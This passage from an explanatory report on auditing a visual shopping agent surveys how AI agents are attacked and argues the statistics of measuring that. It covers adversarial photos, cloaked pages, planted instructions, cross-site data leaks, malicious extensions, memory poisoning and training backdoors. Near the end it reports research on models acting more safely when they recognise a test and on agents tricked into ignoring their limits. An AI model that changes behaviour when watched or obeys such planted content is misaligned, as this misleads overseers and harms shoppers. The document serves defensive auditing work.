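Some earlier attacks altered the entire screenshot, which no ordinary seller or advertiser could do. Dai and colleagues confined their attack to one region of about 300 by 300 pixels, such as an ad slot or a seller's content block. They selected 163 tasks from saved pages of 137 real websites and tried to make the agent take a specific action that would benefit the attacker.

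Across four open models in one agent framework, the agent chose both the attacker's action and the right page element in 70% to 97% of tasks. In OpenClaw, another agent framework, the attack success rate reached 98.5%. This measure does not check whether the browser carried out the agent's command.

The region is small compared with a whole page but large for a product photo. It covers about a tenth of a 1280 by 720 screen, similar to the largest photos in Han and colleagues' size test. The attack also succeeded less often when the agent used a different screen resolution, although Dai and colleagues expect that an attacker could prepare for several resolutions.

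They also asked 30 people to compare screenshots in pairs and say which looked malicious. By the published counts, people picked the new attack's screenshot in 22 of 300 comparisons. But the other screenshot always showed an older attack, often with conspicuous text or noise. The test shows that the new images are less obvious than the older ones, but not whether a shopper would notice one on its own. The altered patch can be visible on a plain, light background, which many product photos have.

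### Edits that change what a picture suggests

Attackers can also change the meaning of an image. In *TRAP*, Kang, Yeon and Singh (2025) used an image generator to redraw a picture so that it suggested ideas such as luxury or high quality while still resembling the original. The method doesn't need access to the attacked model's weights. The edits are more like the natural-looking photo edits described earlier than invisible noise.

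Kang and colleagues started with 100 deliberately poor images, each of which a model chose from a set of four less than a quarter of the time. After the edits, the attack succeeded for all 100 images on three open models, while earlier methods succeeded for at most 36%. But an attack counted as successful if the model chose the edited image in more than a quarter of repeated trials, so a 100% success rate does not mean that the models always chose the edited image. An image chosen 26 times out of 100 would pass, which is barely better than chance. Success stayed high when the researchers raised the threshold somewhat, so many images were chosen more often than that.

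Seip and Hein tried the same method in their imitation shop and found no benefit. Agents chose the edited products 17.6% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the originals. Many of the generated images looked unnatural, which may have made agents less likely to choose them. The two results are compatible because Kang and colleagues started with poor images, while Seip and Hein started with ordinary product photos, and it is easier to make a poor image competitive than to make an ordinary one win. For Cartwright, the auditor should start from photos that a real seller would use and report how often the agent buys the product.

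### From open models to closed products

Most of these attacks require the weights, but companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models secret. An attacker would have to rely on transfer. Three of the studies tested it on agents:

| Study | Model used to compute the image | Model under test | Attack success rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | One open model | Close relatives of that model | 81% to 94% | – |
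| Han and colleagues | One open model | Open models from other families | 5% to 24% | – |
| Dai and colleagues | LLaVA, an open model | GPT-5.4 | 8.4% | 13.5% with visible planted text |
| Dai and colleagues | LLaVA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.2% | 12.3% with visible planted text |
| Seip and Hein | Three open models together | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 25% | 21% to 24% with the original photo |
| Seip and Hein | Three open models together | GPT-5.4 nano | 18% to 19% | 21% to 24% with the original photo |

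On the closed models, the altered images did about as well as visible text or an untouched photo. This suggests that a seller who uses an open model to alter a photo would gain little from agents built on closed models.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports more worrying results. Images computed on a group of open models got GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to describe something that was not there. The best success rates were 93% with no prior requests to these closed models and 97% with a limited number. The attacker controlled the whole image and needed only a wrong description. In an online shop, the product photo is a small part of the screenshot, and the agent has to choose that product over others. A wrong description could still mislead a shopper's agent, for instance if it says a plastic kettle is steel.

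Transfer also depends on which model is used to compute the images and which model is attacked. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) tested models that match images with text. Average success on other models ranged from 47% to 71%, depending on which model the researchers used to compute the images. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found that small closed models from the GPT-5 series resisted transferred attacks better than those from the GPT-4.1 series. Newer models may therefore be harder to fool, although neither study tested agents.

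Visible messages transfer between models far more easily than computed images do. Zhang and colleagues tested hostile pop-ups that had worked on one open model against agents running on two models from other families. The pop-ups succeeded in 80% to 97% of cases. Any capable model can read a pop-up, whereas a computed image exploits details of how particular models process pixels.

None of these studies combined the stronger transfer method with a small product photo on a shop page. If a closed product resists transferred photos, it may be robust, or the attacks may have been too weak. The developer could find out by running a white-box test itself or letting an auditor run one remotely.

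An auditor who runs only black-box tests can miss a serious weakness. Seip and Hein tried two attacks that did not use the model's weights, and the agents chose the target product 19.7% and 17.6% of the time, no more often than with the original photo. Under the white-box attack, which did use the weights, the agents chose it 83.7% of the time.

Keeping a modified version of an open model secret offers limited protection. Seip and Hein tested their altered photos on four models that other developers had made by further training the open ones. The success rate stayed within 3 percentage points of the original on three of these models. It fell by 37 to 46 points on the fourth but remained above the rate for unaltered photos.

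### What safeguards can do

An altered photo contains no planted instruction for Cartwright's detector to find, and the agent's final action is an ordinary purchase. In Han and colleagues' tests, a detector for hostile text on the page lowered the attack success rate only from 91.9% to 86.5%, and a tool that checks for risky actions did not lower it.

Compressing the photo can destroy some of the computed changes. It cut the attack's success rate to 75.2% in Han and colleagues' study. In Seip and Hein's study, where the permitted changes were half as large, it cut the rate to between 19% and 28%, close to the rate for original photos. But when Seip and Hein took compression into account when altering the photos, the rate rose to between 32% and 53%. An auditor who tests compression as a safeguard has to include photos altered with compression in mind.

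Another defence replaced the numbers on the list of page elements with random codes. It reduced attack success on retail tasks from 93.8% to 11.7%, but the agents then completed only 15.9% of their normal tasks, so the apparent safety came mostly from the agents no longer working properly.

### A proposed test for Cartwright

Researchers have established methods for attacking agents with altered images, but the following audit procedure is a proposal.

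1. A specialist prepares altered photos of the $38 kettle using Cartwright's model, within an agreed limit on how far the colours may change. People who have not seen the originals check whether the photos look normal.
2. The auditor tests each altered photo alongside two controls, the original photo and a copy with random noise of the same strength. If the noisy copy has the same effect, Cartwright is reacting to image quality and not to the computed changes.
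3. The photo appears at its normal thumbnail size, in different positions, among different kettles and in several window sizes. The shop resizes and compresses it as a real shop would.
4. The order record shows the outcome, as in the earlier tests.
5. The auditor runs the same attack method on an open agent that earlier studies have shown to be vulnerable. If it fails there too, Cartwright's good result probably reflects a faulty attack.

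The report should state what access the auditor had, what changes to the images were allowed and how much computing time was used, because a low success rate means little without these details. Dai and colleagues needed about an hour per image. At that speed, processing 100 photos one after another would take roughly 100 hours, more than half of the week that some outside evaluators get.

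## Working out what the results show

An audit covers a limited number of runs, so every rate it reports has a margin of error, even a rate of zero. Readers can learn to calculate this margin from the figures that AI developers publish about their own agents, mostly in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models.

### A result of zero

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a test of planted instructions in 129 browser scenarios, with 10 attacks in each. With the company's strongest safeguards on, every attack failed. The Decoder reported that the model may have solved prompt injection in browsers.

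Suppose that attacks would succeed in a share *p* of all scenarios like these. One scenario then has a chance of 1 − *p* of showing no success, and *n* independent scenarios have a chance of (1 − *p*)ⁿ of all showing none. To find the highest *p* that is still plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

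*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If an agent has no failures in 129 scenarios, the statistical rule of three puts the upper limit on its true failure rate at about 3/129, or 2.3%. If the true rate were higher than that, a test of this size would find no failures less than 5% of the time. The probability that the true rate is below 2.3% also depends on what was known before the test, so it is not necessarily 95%.

| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
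|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 129 | 2.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

To show that a failure rate is below 0.1%, an auditor needs about 3,000 clean runs. If one run fails, the auditor needs about 4,700 runs in total, because the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, covers a later version of the browser test with 110 scenarios. With safeguards on, attacks succeeded in none of the scenarios against Fable 5.1 and in one against the older Fable 5. The upper limits on the two failure rates are 2.7% and 4.2%, so this result alone is weak evidence that the newer model is safer.

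The 129 scenarios are a safer basis for the limit than the 1,290 attempts on Opus 5. Counting attempts would lower the limit to 0.2%, but it would treat ten attempts on the same page as ten independent tests. Without safeguards, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 3.7% of attempts. If each attempt had had the same independent chance of success, about 40 scenarios would have had at least one success. Only 11 did, so attempts in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. Even 129 is too high a count if many of the scenarios are variations on a few templates. The limit also applies only to pages like the ones in the test.

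The rule of three accounts for chance but not for mistakes in the test. In July, Anthropic reported that attacks on Opus 5 as a computer-use agent succeeded in 0.39% of attempts when the model answered without reasoning first. The security firm Gray Swan later found that the model had been reasoning during those runs. With the setting corrected, Anthropic reported 3.57%, about nine times as high.

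GPT-6 Astra never attacked the decoy targets in a difficult hacking test, but OpenAI similarly warns in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that this does not establish how the model would behave in real-world settings.

### What repeated attempts do

A real attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

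1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Gray Swan runs competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents, and has built a benchmark from attacks that worked on several models. In July, single attack attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time across 28 scenarios. The formula predicts a success rate of 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or 3.0%, after 15 attempts, but Anthropic reported 2.0%. Rounding does not explain the gap, because even a single-attempt rate of 0.15% would give 2.2%.

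This is probably because the successes are concentrated in a few scenarios. Suppose they all come from one of the 28. For the average to be 0.2%, the rate in that scenario has to be 28 × 0.2%, or 5.6%. The probability of at least one success in 15 attempts there would be 1 − 0.944¹⁵, or 58%. With the other 27 scenarios at zero, the average over all 28 would be 2.1%, close to the published figure. Other patterns would fit too, but any concentration lowers the average after many attempts, because repeated successes in the same scenario count only once. The gap is wider for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. From its single-attempt rate of 3.1%, the formula predicts 38% after 15 attempts, but the published figure is 20.0%.

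An average attack success rate can hide a serious weakness in one scenario. When Opus 5 ran as a computer-use agent with reasoning on, attacks succeeded in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts in the July test. All 15 successes came from one of the 14 scenarios, where the success rate was 7.5%. A user whose task resembles that scenario faces a much higher risk than the average, and the developer knows which scenario to work on.

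Repeated attempts can make an attack much more likely to succeed. According to VentureBeat, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, succeeded 17.8% of the time in a graphical interface without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If the attempts were independent, the rate without safeguards would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt and been close to 100% by the 25th, so in some scenarios all 200 attempts evidently failed.

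The two final percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number used in Anthropic's later computer-use tests. If they were calculated from those 14 scenarios, 78.6% means the attacker eventually succeeded in 11 of them. With so few scenarios, the 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from about 49% to 95%.

For Cartwright, the auditor should report both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios with at least one success. The developer should also get the result for each scenario.

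### How many trials a preference test needs

If Cartwright buys the $38 kettle at a rate of *p*₁ with a plain photo and *p*₂ with a sunlit one, and each rate comes from *n* trials, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about

1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*)

Yu and colleagues changed the design of shop pages and ran 50 trials per version. With that many trials, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two rates near one half is 1.96 × √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50), or about 20 percentage points. If Cartwright bought the $38 kettle in 20 of 50 runs with the plain photo and in 27 of 50 with the sunlit one, the 14-point rise could easily be due to chance.

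Pooling trials from several pages narrows the margin. One of Yu and colleagues' click rates was 0.8%, which cannot come from 50 trials because a single click would be 2%. It is presumably an average over the study's five websites. With 250 trials per version, the margin falls to about 9 points. The 14-point rise that an orange background produced in OpenAI's agent would then be too large to attribute to chance, whereas 50 trials on a single page would not rule chance out. However, pooling can hide an effect that raises clicks on one site and lowers them on another. Repeated trials on five pages are also weaker evidence about shops in general than the same number of trials spread over many pages.

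Small effects require many more runs. About 770 runs per version gives a margin of error of 5 points, but the test would still miss a true 5-point shift about half the time. Detecting that shift 80% of the time takes about 1,570 runs per version.

Testing many versions raises the chance of at least one false positive. At the usual 5% threshold, a version with no effect has a 1 in 20 chance of appearing to have one. Yu and colleagues tested 48 variants. If none had any effect, testing an agent would still produce an average of 2.4 false positives (48 × 0.05). If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 91%.

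One remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it from 5% to about 0.1%. With 50 trials per version, a difference would have to exceed about 33 percentage points to count, so the auditor would miss many real effects. Retesting usually makes better use of the runs. The auditor tests all 48 variants, then runs a larger set of new trials on only those that appeared to have an effect. Of the 2.4 expected false positives, only about 0.12 would pass a second test at the 5% level.

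The retest also gives a less biased estimate of an effect's size. A variant that stands out among 48 often does so partly by chance, so its first result tends to be too high. The audit report should give the figure from the retest and state how many variants the auditor tried at the start.

### Why developers' rates are hard to compare

Published attack success rates for a single model can differ greatly. The table shows the rates for Claude Opus 5 without safeguards specific to planted instructions, as reported in Anthropic's July and September system cards.

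| Test | July | September | Known change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, per attempt | 0.56% | 2.68% | An older model now answered some requests |
| Coding with a stronger attacker, per attempt | – | 90.93% | The attacker had trained for longer and on more varied attacks |
| Computer use without reasoning, per attempt | 0.39% | 3.57% | Gray Swan corrected the reasoning setting |
| Browser use, per attempt | 3.70% | 2.09% | 110 scenarios replaced the earlier 129 |
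| Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 2.0% | 4.8% | The benchmark grew from 28 to 37 scenarios, with more attacks |

Attacker strength made the largest difference. Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test, not a realistic threat, because that attacker trained on the same 40 scenarios it then attacked. In the September coding test with the original attacker, a safety filter handed many requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which supplied 57% of the valid responses. The 2.68% rate therefore applies to the whole system and not to Opus 5 alone.

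Comparisons between companies are harder still. OpenAI's own test of planted instructions and Gray Swan's benchmark rank the three GPT-5.6 models in opposite orders. In OpenAI's test, attacks succeeded 2.94% of the time against Luna, 3.32% against Terra and 3.77% against Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the success rates within 15 attempts were 43.9% against Luna, 30.4% against Terra and 20.0% against Sol, as Anthropic reported in July.

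A model may score differently on two versions of a benchmark with the same name. OpenAI's September card reports 27.0% for Sol on a larger version of Gray Swan's benchmark, compared with 20.0% in Anthropic's July card. The same OpenAI card reports 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra within 15 attempts, while Anthropic's September card reports 1.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. These two tests used almost the same number of attacks (1,810 and 1,804), so the gap probably reflects a real difference on attacks of this kind. However, Astra had its safeguards on, while Fable 5.1 had none specific to planted instructions but could hand some requests to an older model.

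Fable 5.1's overall figure of 1.0% combines three kinds of task, so it may also be the wrong one for a shopping agent. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 4.1% of cases for computer use, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tools. An auditor of a shopping agent that operates a computer should start from the 4.1%.

Some published rates measure errors that agents make without being attacked. OpenAI tested Astra on workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and recorded unauthorised transactions in 6.8% of the relevant cases. The rate was 4.3% when the model had instructions about when to ask the user for approval. For a shopping agent, these rates may be more informative than the 0.21% success rate of planted instructions in OpenAI's own test, but they aren't directly comparable with it because only the 0.21% figure measures attacks.

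Companies also differ in what they publish. In June 2026, VentureBeat compared the safety documents for recent models from four companies. Anthropic reported tests of planted instructions for four kinds of agent task, OpenAI and Meta for one each, and Google for none. OpenAI has published more since then. Developers release new models every few months, so an auditor should check that a published rate applies to the exact model version the agent uses.

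There seems to be no accepted pass mark for any of these rates. Under a limit of 1% of attempts, Opus 5 would have passed July's coding test and failed September's, so a pass mark means little unless it specifies the scenarios, the attacker and the number of attempts. The acceptable rate also depends on how often users encounter an attack and how much harm it does. If agents encounter 10 million hostile pages a year, a success rate of 0.1% means 10,000 successful attacks. That may be tolerable if each attack costs the user $4, but not if each reveals a home address.

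### Cartwright's results

The following audit results for Cartwright 1.0 are invented. The upper limit for the zero comes from the rule of three, and the other ranges come from standard formulas for proportions.

| Test | Sample | Result | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the $38 kettle with a plain photo, then with a sunlit one | 400 runs each | 15%, then 29% | A rise of 8 to 20 points |
| Pays for a preselected warranty | 100 runs | 44% | 35% to 54% |
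| Follows a message from the fixed set, detector on | 150 scenarios | 0% | Up to 2.0% |
| Follows a message from the fixed set, detector off | 150 scenarios | 12 (8%) | 5% to 13% |
| Follows a message that an attacker may revise 50 times, detector on | 30 scenarios | 9 (30%) | 17% to 48% |
| Detector interrupts a legitimate notice | 150 notices | 6 (4%) | 2% to 8% |
| Buys the $38 kettle in most runs after computed changes to its photo | 20 photos | 9 (45%) | 26% to 66% |

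The sample column is needed to interpret the ranges. All 100 warranty runs used the same page, so the range of 35% to 54% describes how Cartwright behaves on that page, not how it handles preselected extras in general. The last row counts photos instead of runs because ten runs with the same photo are not independent. In that test, a seller could try all 20 photos and would need only one to work.

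A marketing department would probably like to quote the result of zero successful attacks. The strongest claim the auditor could make about it is something like this: "In 150 scenarios on an invented shop, no message from our fixed set diverted Cartwright 1.0 with its default settings and detector on; if these scenarios are independent and typical, such messages are unlikely to succeed in more than 2% of cases." The next sentence should report that an attacker who could revise each message 50 times succeeded in 9 of 30 scenarios.

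The auditor can say even less about the detector. With the detector off, Cartwright followed the message in only 12 of the 150 scenarios, so the model would probably have resisted in the other 138 anyway. The evidence that the detector works therefore rests on about 12 cases. The rule of three is too rough for so small a sample, but the exact equation gives an upper limit of 22% on the detector's miss rate. Even with a perfect score, this audit can't rule out that the detector misses one in five of the messages that the model would otherwise follow.

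## Listing what the audit would miss on the open web

The zero in Cartwright's results, with its upper limit of 2.0%, applies only to pages like the 150 in the test. On the open web, customers will use Cartwright on pages the auditor never saw, in browsers full of other software. The auditor can cover some of these conditions with more testing before release. Others appear only once the agent has users, and a few have no reliable test.

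### Pages that nobody sampled

A small sample will probably miss a rare kind of page. Suppose one page in 10,000 contains an attack the auditor did not think of. The chance that 150 randomly chosen pages include one is 1 − 0.9999¹⁵⁰, or 1.5%. The auditor would need about 30,000 pages for a 95% chance of including one. If 10 million users' agents each open 20 pages in a week, they will open such a page about 20,000 times.

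The sample also becomes outdated as websites change, and pages vary between visitors. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) visited popular websites under the names of AI agents for their paper *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*. Of the sites they reached from a university network, 21% refused a visitor that called itself ChatGPT-User, compared with 16% from a home connection and 12% from a data centre. The last two figures cover fewer sites and only their home pages, so the type of connection may not explain the whole difference.

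An auditor can deal with this variation by testing from home connections, with ordinary customer accounts. But the developer can find pages created after the audit only by watching what happens after release, for instance by collecting the pages behind disputed orders.

### Pages that change when an agent visits

A website can send one page to people and another to agents, a practice called cloaking. A browser's request for a page includes a User-Agent string, which names the software, and some AI products put their own name there. A site needs only one rule to send a different page to any visitor with that name. Spammers have long done this to search engines, but people who clicked on a search result saw the page sent to people and could notice the trick. Someone who receives only an agent's answer doesn't see that page, so they can't check the answer against it.

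The security firm SPLX demonstrated the effect in *OpenAI's new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025). In one of two demonstrations, its researchers invented a job and five candidates, each with a web page. Four pages were the same for every visitor, but the fifth, for a candidate called Natalie Carter, showed AI visitors grander job titles and extra claims of leadership. Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, scored Carter 88 out of 100 and ranked her first. When the researchers gave the same model the résumés that people see, it scored her 26 and ranked her last, while the other four scores stayed the same. SPLX sells AI security, and both demonstrations used invented people on pages it built itself, so they show that cloaking can work but not how often it happens.

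Chen, Chen and Karray measured how often websites serve different content depending on the software requesting the page. Ordinary pages change between visits because adverts and headlines rotate, so simply comparing two copies raises false alarms. This comparison flagged 7.2% of sites even when both requests came from the same browser. The researchers therefore requested each page several times as Chrome to measure its normal variation, and counted a difference only if it exceeded that variation.

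ChatGPT-User got the same page as Chrome on 74% of sites, a refusal on 21% and an altered page on 5%. Most alterations had little to do with AI, since an unknown research bot also got an altered page on 2.9% of sites. The researchers checked the suspicious text by hand and found that only four of about 4,700 sites had text for AI systems that they didn't send to browsers. One was a major news publisher that showed agents a bank's sponsored message.

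Cloaked text therefore seems rare so far. These figures don't cover cloaked images, because the detector compares only text. If a shop sent agents the sunlit kettle photo and people the plain one, the detector would miss it.

Cartwright could use an ordinary browser's name, but a shop might still recognise it from its behaviour. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven browsing agents and 56 students book flights, shop and post in a forum on a test website. Some agents pasted text instead of typing it, or jumped to a button without moving the mouse. A program trained on such habits detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's commercial bot detector detected one. The students came from a single university, and future agents may behave more like people. The study also doesn't show that any shop uses these signals for cloaking.

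Cloaking can mislead the auditor as well. According to *A Whole New World* (2025), malicious sites show security bots a harmless page to stay online longer. An auditor who collects pages with an automated crawler might save only the harmless versions.

An auditor could partly close this gap by opening each page in Cartwright and in a person's browser at almost the same time, then comparing the screenshots. Repeated visits would show how much the page normally varies. Chen, Chen and Karray covered nearly 20,000 pages in about two hours on one computer, although comparing screenshots would take longer. The result would hold only for the sites and days the auditor checked. After release, Cartwright could make the same comparison itself before expensive purchases.

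### Routes that the picture does not show

A screenshot shows a link's label but not its address. In the kettle example, the list of page elements doesn't include the address either, so a link labelled "Steel kettle, $34" could lead to another site. The auditor can test for this before release with links whose labels and destinations differ, and the harness can check each address before it clicks.

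Some agents also read text that people can't see. The *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* describes news sites that load an article and then cover it with a request to subscribe. The AI browsers Atlas and Comet could still read the text underneath. A hostile message could be hidden in the same place, so the test pages should include hidden text as well as visible pop-ups.

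The auditor should also test more than planted instructions. *WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers* argues that earlier work overlooked ordinary web attacks, including tricks designed for people. It lists 20 attacks and shows that 10 familiar web threats can return, often in a stronger form, once page content can influence an agent.

#### Data that crosses between sites

A browser's same-origin policy normally stops one site from reading or changing another's content. If a shop page shows the user's address and contains an advert from another site, the policy prevents the advert's code from reading the address. But an agent that reads the whole page can see both. If text in the advert causes the agent to copy the address into the advert's form, the advert's code can then read it despite the policy.

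In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) describe tests they ran at the University of Washington in January and February 2026 on seven browsers with built-in agents. They built harmless test pages on separate sites and asked each agent what it could see and do. The table shows some of the results, with Atlas's two modes listed separately.

| Browser and agent | Reads a frame from another site | Reads hidden page elements | Reads a masked password | Types text when the page asks |
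|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | Yes | If logged in | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, standard mode | No | Yes | No | With permission |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | No | No |
| Brave, Edge and Firefox | No | No | No | No |

Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out a complete data theft only on Atlas in agent mode. Claude for Chrome, Gemini and Comet also had the access needed for this, but they refused to follow the simple planted instructions, and the researchers did not try more sophisticated ones. The separation between sites in these browsers is therefore only as strong as the model's resistance to planted instructions.

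The three most restricted products were safer partly because they could do less, since none of them could type into a page. The one complete theft in the tests was on Atlas, which has probably since been discontinued. Zahn (2026) reported in *Claude, Gemini, Comet* that OpenAI was due to close it on August 9.

It looks possible to close most of this gap before release. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, found that existing products often moved data between sites even when nobody attacked them. They then built a safeguard into an open-source browser. It kept different sites' data separate, and the agent remained useful and ran only slightly slower. For Cartwright, the auditor could put a made-up secret on one test site and check whether it reaches another.

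#### Other software in the browser

Browser extensions are small programs that users add to their browsers, and some can change pages or observe what the user does. An auditor who uses a newly installed browser will miss any malicious extensions that customers may have. Security Boulevard's *Widely Used Malicious Extensions Steal ChatGPT, DeepSeek Conversations* (2025) describes a Chrome extension with more than 6 million users that collected their conversations with chatbots.

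In September 2026, a researcher showed that a single browser extension could take control of the AI features in five products, including Gemini in Chrome, Comet and Claude's extension. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) reports that Google and Microsoft have issued patches. Such an attack doesn't need a misleading image or message on the shop's page, so even a perfect visual test would miss it. The auditor could install a hostile extension for some runs, but can't try every extension that customers might have. A simpler solution would be to run Cartwright in a separate browser that allows no extensions.

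### Flaws found after release

Researchers kept finding serious flaws in AI browsers in 2026. In June, the security firm LayerX reported that all six browsers and plug-ins it tested had leaked login credentials (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*). LayerX said OpenAI fixed the problem, Anthropic's fix failed, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and three smaller companies did not reply. In July, four teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). In August, Zahn reported an attack that took over five AI browsers through a single email.

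An outside audit before release does not prevent this. Trail of Bits examined Comet before launch, yet Comet was among the six products in LayerX's test. The audit may still have been worthwhile, since it found other ways to steal data. Cartwright's audit could not have found the August flaw because email is outside its scope.

Many of these reports come from firms that sell protection, and they describe demonstrations on the researchers' own accounts. They don't show how many customers lost anything, and they can't be used to calculate a failure rate because researchers seldom publish attacks that didn't work. But they are good evidence that products reach customers with flaws despite earlier testing. The developer needs a way for outsiders to report such flaws, and staff who can fix them quickly.

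### An agent that recognises the test

An agent may behave better in a test if it can tell that it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models 1,000 records of tests and real use, some from web-browsing agents. Given one record of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for people.

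Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) studied covert actions, such as hiding a rule violation from the user. Models took fewer covert actions when their written reasoning described the situation as a test than when it did not. Experiments that changed this reasoning suggested that the belief that they were being tested caused part of the difference.

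Neither study measured whether an agent that recognises that a shop is invented becomes warier of pop-ups or less influenced by a photo. Such an agent might instead spend more carelessly than it would in a real shop. LayerX's attack worked by convincing the agents that they were playing a game, after which they ignored their usual limits.

The auditor could run the same tests in two shops, one realistic and one with obvious signs of a test, such as invented brands and no customer reviews. If Cartwright resists planted messages much better in the obvious test shop, that result probably won't carry over to customers. Matching results wouldn't rule out that the model behaves better when it recognises a test, because it may have recognised both shops as tests.

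### Hidden triggers

Someone who tampers with a model's training data can plant a trigger, such as a small pattern of pixels, that changes the model's behaviour whenever it appears. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally and passes its tests.

In *VisualTrap*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tampered with the training that teaches a visual agent to find the right place on a screen. Adding a visual trigger to 5% of the training examples was enough to make the agent click on the trigger instead of the intended button. The trigger could be too faint for a person to see, and the attack survived further training on clean data.

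Controlling 5% of a large company's training data would be difficult, but an attacker may not need that much. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a trigger in text models of very different sizes, using about 250 documents each time. The trigger only made the models write gibberish, and nobody appears to have repeated the result with an agent that reads screenshots.

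The auditor can't find a trigger by trying patterns, because even a square of 20 by 20 black or white pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 10¹²⁰. With white-box access, a specialist can search the model for suspicious behaviour, but no known method guarantees that it has no trigger. A cryptographic hash can confirm that Cartwright uses the same file that the model's maker published, but it will also match if that file already contained the trigger.

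### Long tasks and memory

In repeatable tests, every run starts from the same state, so nothing from one run can affect the next. Customers use the same agent for months, and it may remember earlier pages. Near the end of the Washington experiments, Comet listed animals that a fictional user liked, drawing on several pages it had visited earlier. If one of those pages had contained a false statement, Comet might have included it in the answer. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that this can happen without a planted instruction, since the agent only has to read the page once.

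Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues found that instructions hidden in an agent's memory files can affect later sessions as well as the current one, according to a summary of their July 2026 preprint from the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab. How well the attack works depends on the system, the model and the attacker's goal.

For Cartwright, the auditor could test memory in two sessions. In the first, the agent visits a shop that falsely describes itself as the user's usual supplier. In the second, it shops for a kettle on a clean page. If it looks for the false supplier, the first page has influenced the second session. The auditor could run a few such tests before release.

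Harm that builds up over many orders is harder to test. If manipulation adds $4 to one order a week, the user loses $208 in a year, but no single order comes near the $200 limit. Most of the visual studies described earlier end after one purchase or one form, so they can't show whether small errors accumulate or whether the agent eventually corrects them. To find out, the developer would have to follow customers' orders over time.

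### Sellers who learn what agents like

If sellers start to favour the kinds of photos that agents choose most often, the pages in the audit will no longer resemble the market. Publishing the audit could speed this up, because sellers could learn from it which photos work.

Some publishers and advertisers are already adapting text for AI agents. *Time* magazine began selling adverts aimed at AI agents in the summer of 2026, with Ally Bank among the first buyers (Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents* covers the business side). The adverts are written as questions and answers and labelled as sponsored. Afterwards, the advertising company Mobian puts the same questions to AI search engines and measures how favourably they describe the brand. Lane (2026), in *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, confirmed with live requests that the site has a version of its content only for machines.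 Smaller publishers can install aiMiles, a plug-in that recognises more than 25 AI bots and adds a sponsored message to the pages they receive.

Some companies address AI systems openly. Chen, Chen and Karray found that 17% of the popular websites they reached publish llms.txt, a file written for language models. On about 70 sites, the file includes instructions on how to describe the company, which pages to prefer or which products to recommend. In tests, including these instructions raised the share of answers that followed them by about 7 percentage points.

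These sources contain no evidence of the same behaviour with product photos. The photo searches by Cherep and colleagues show that sellers could adapt, and Mobian's repeated measurements resemble the feedback such a search needs. But *Time*'s pages for agents contain no images. If shops also move to text for agents, sellers may focus their effort on that text, and visual preferences would matter less.

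An audit before release can't measure how sellers will respond to the agent. After release, the auditor could repeat the photo tests every few months with current listings. If the photos in those listings increasingly resemble the ones the agent chose in earlier searches, sellers may be adapting to it, although they may also be trying to appeal to human shoppers, who like many of the same photos.

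### One flaw in many copies

Many users share the same model, so a flaw may affect all of them at once. Suppose a hostile photo has a 1% chance of fooling an agent. If 10 million agents react independently, it will fool about 100,000 of them. If all 10 million are copies that react identically, it will fool all of them or none. The average is the same in both cases, but an attacker who can keep trying benefits from identical copies. With 100 independent photos, the chance that at least one fools every copy is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

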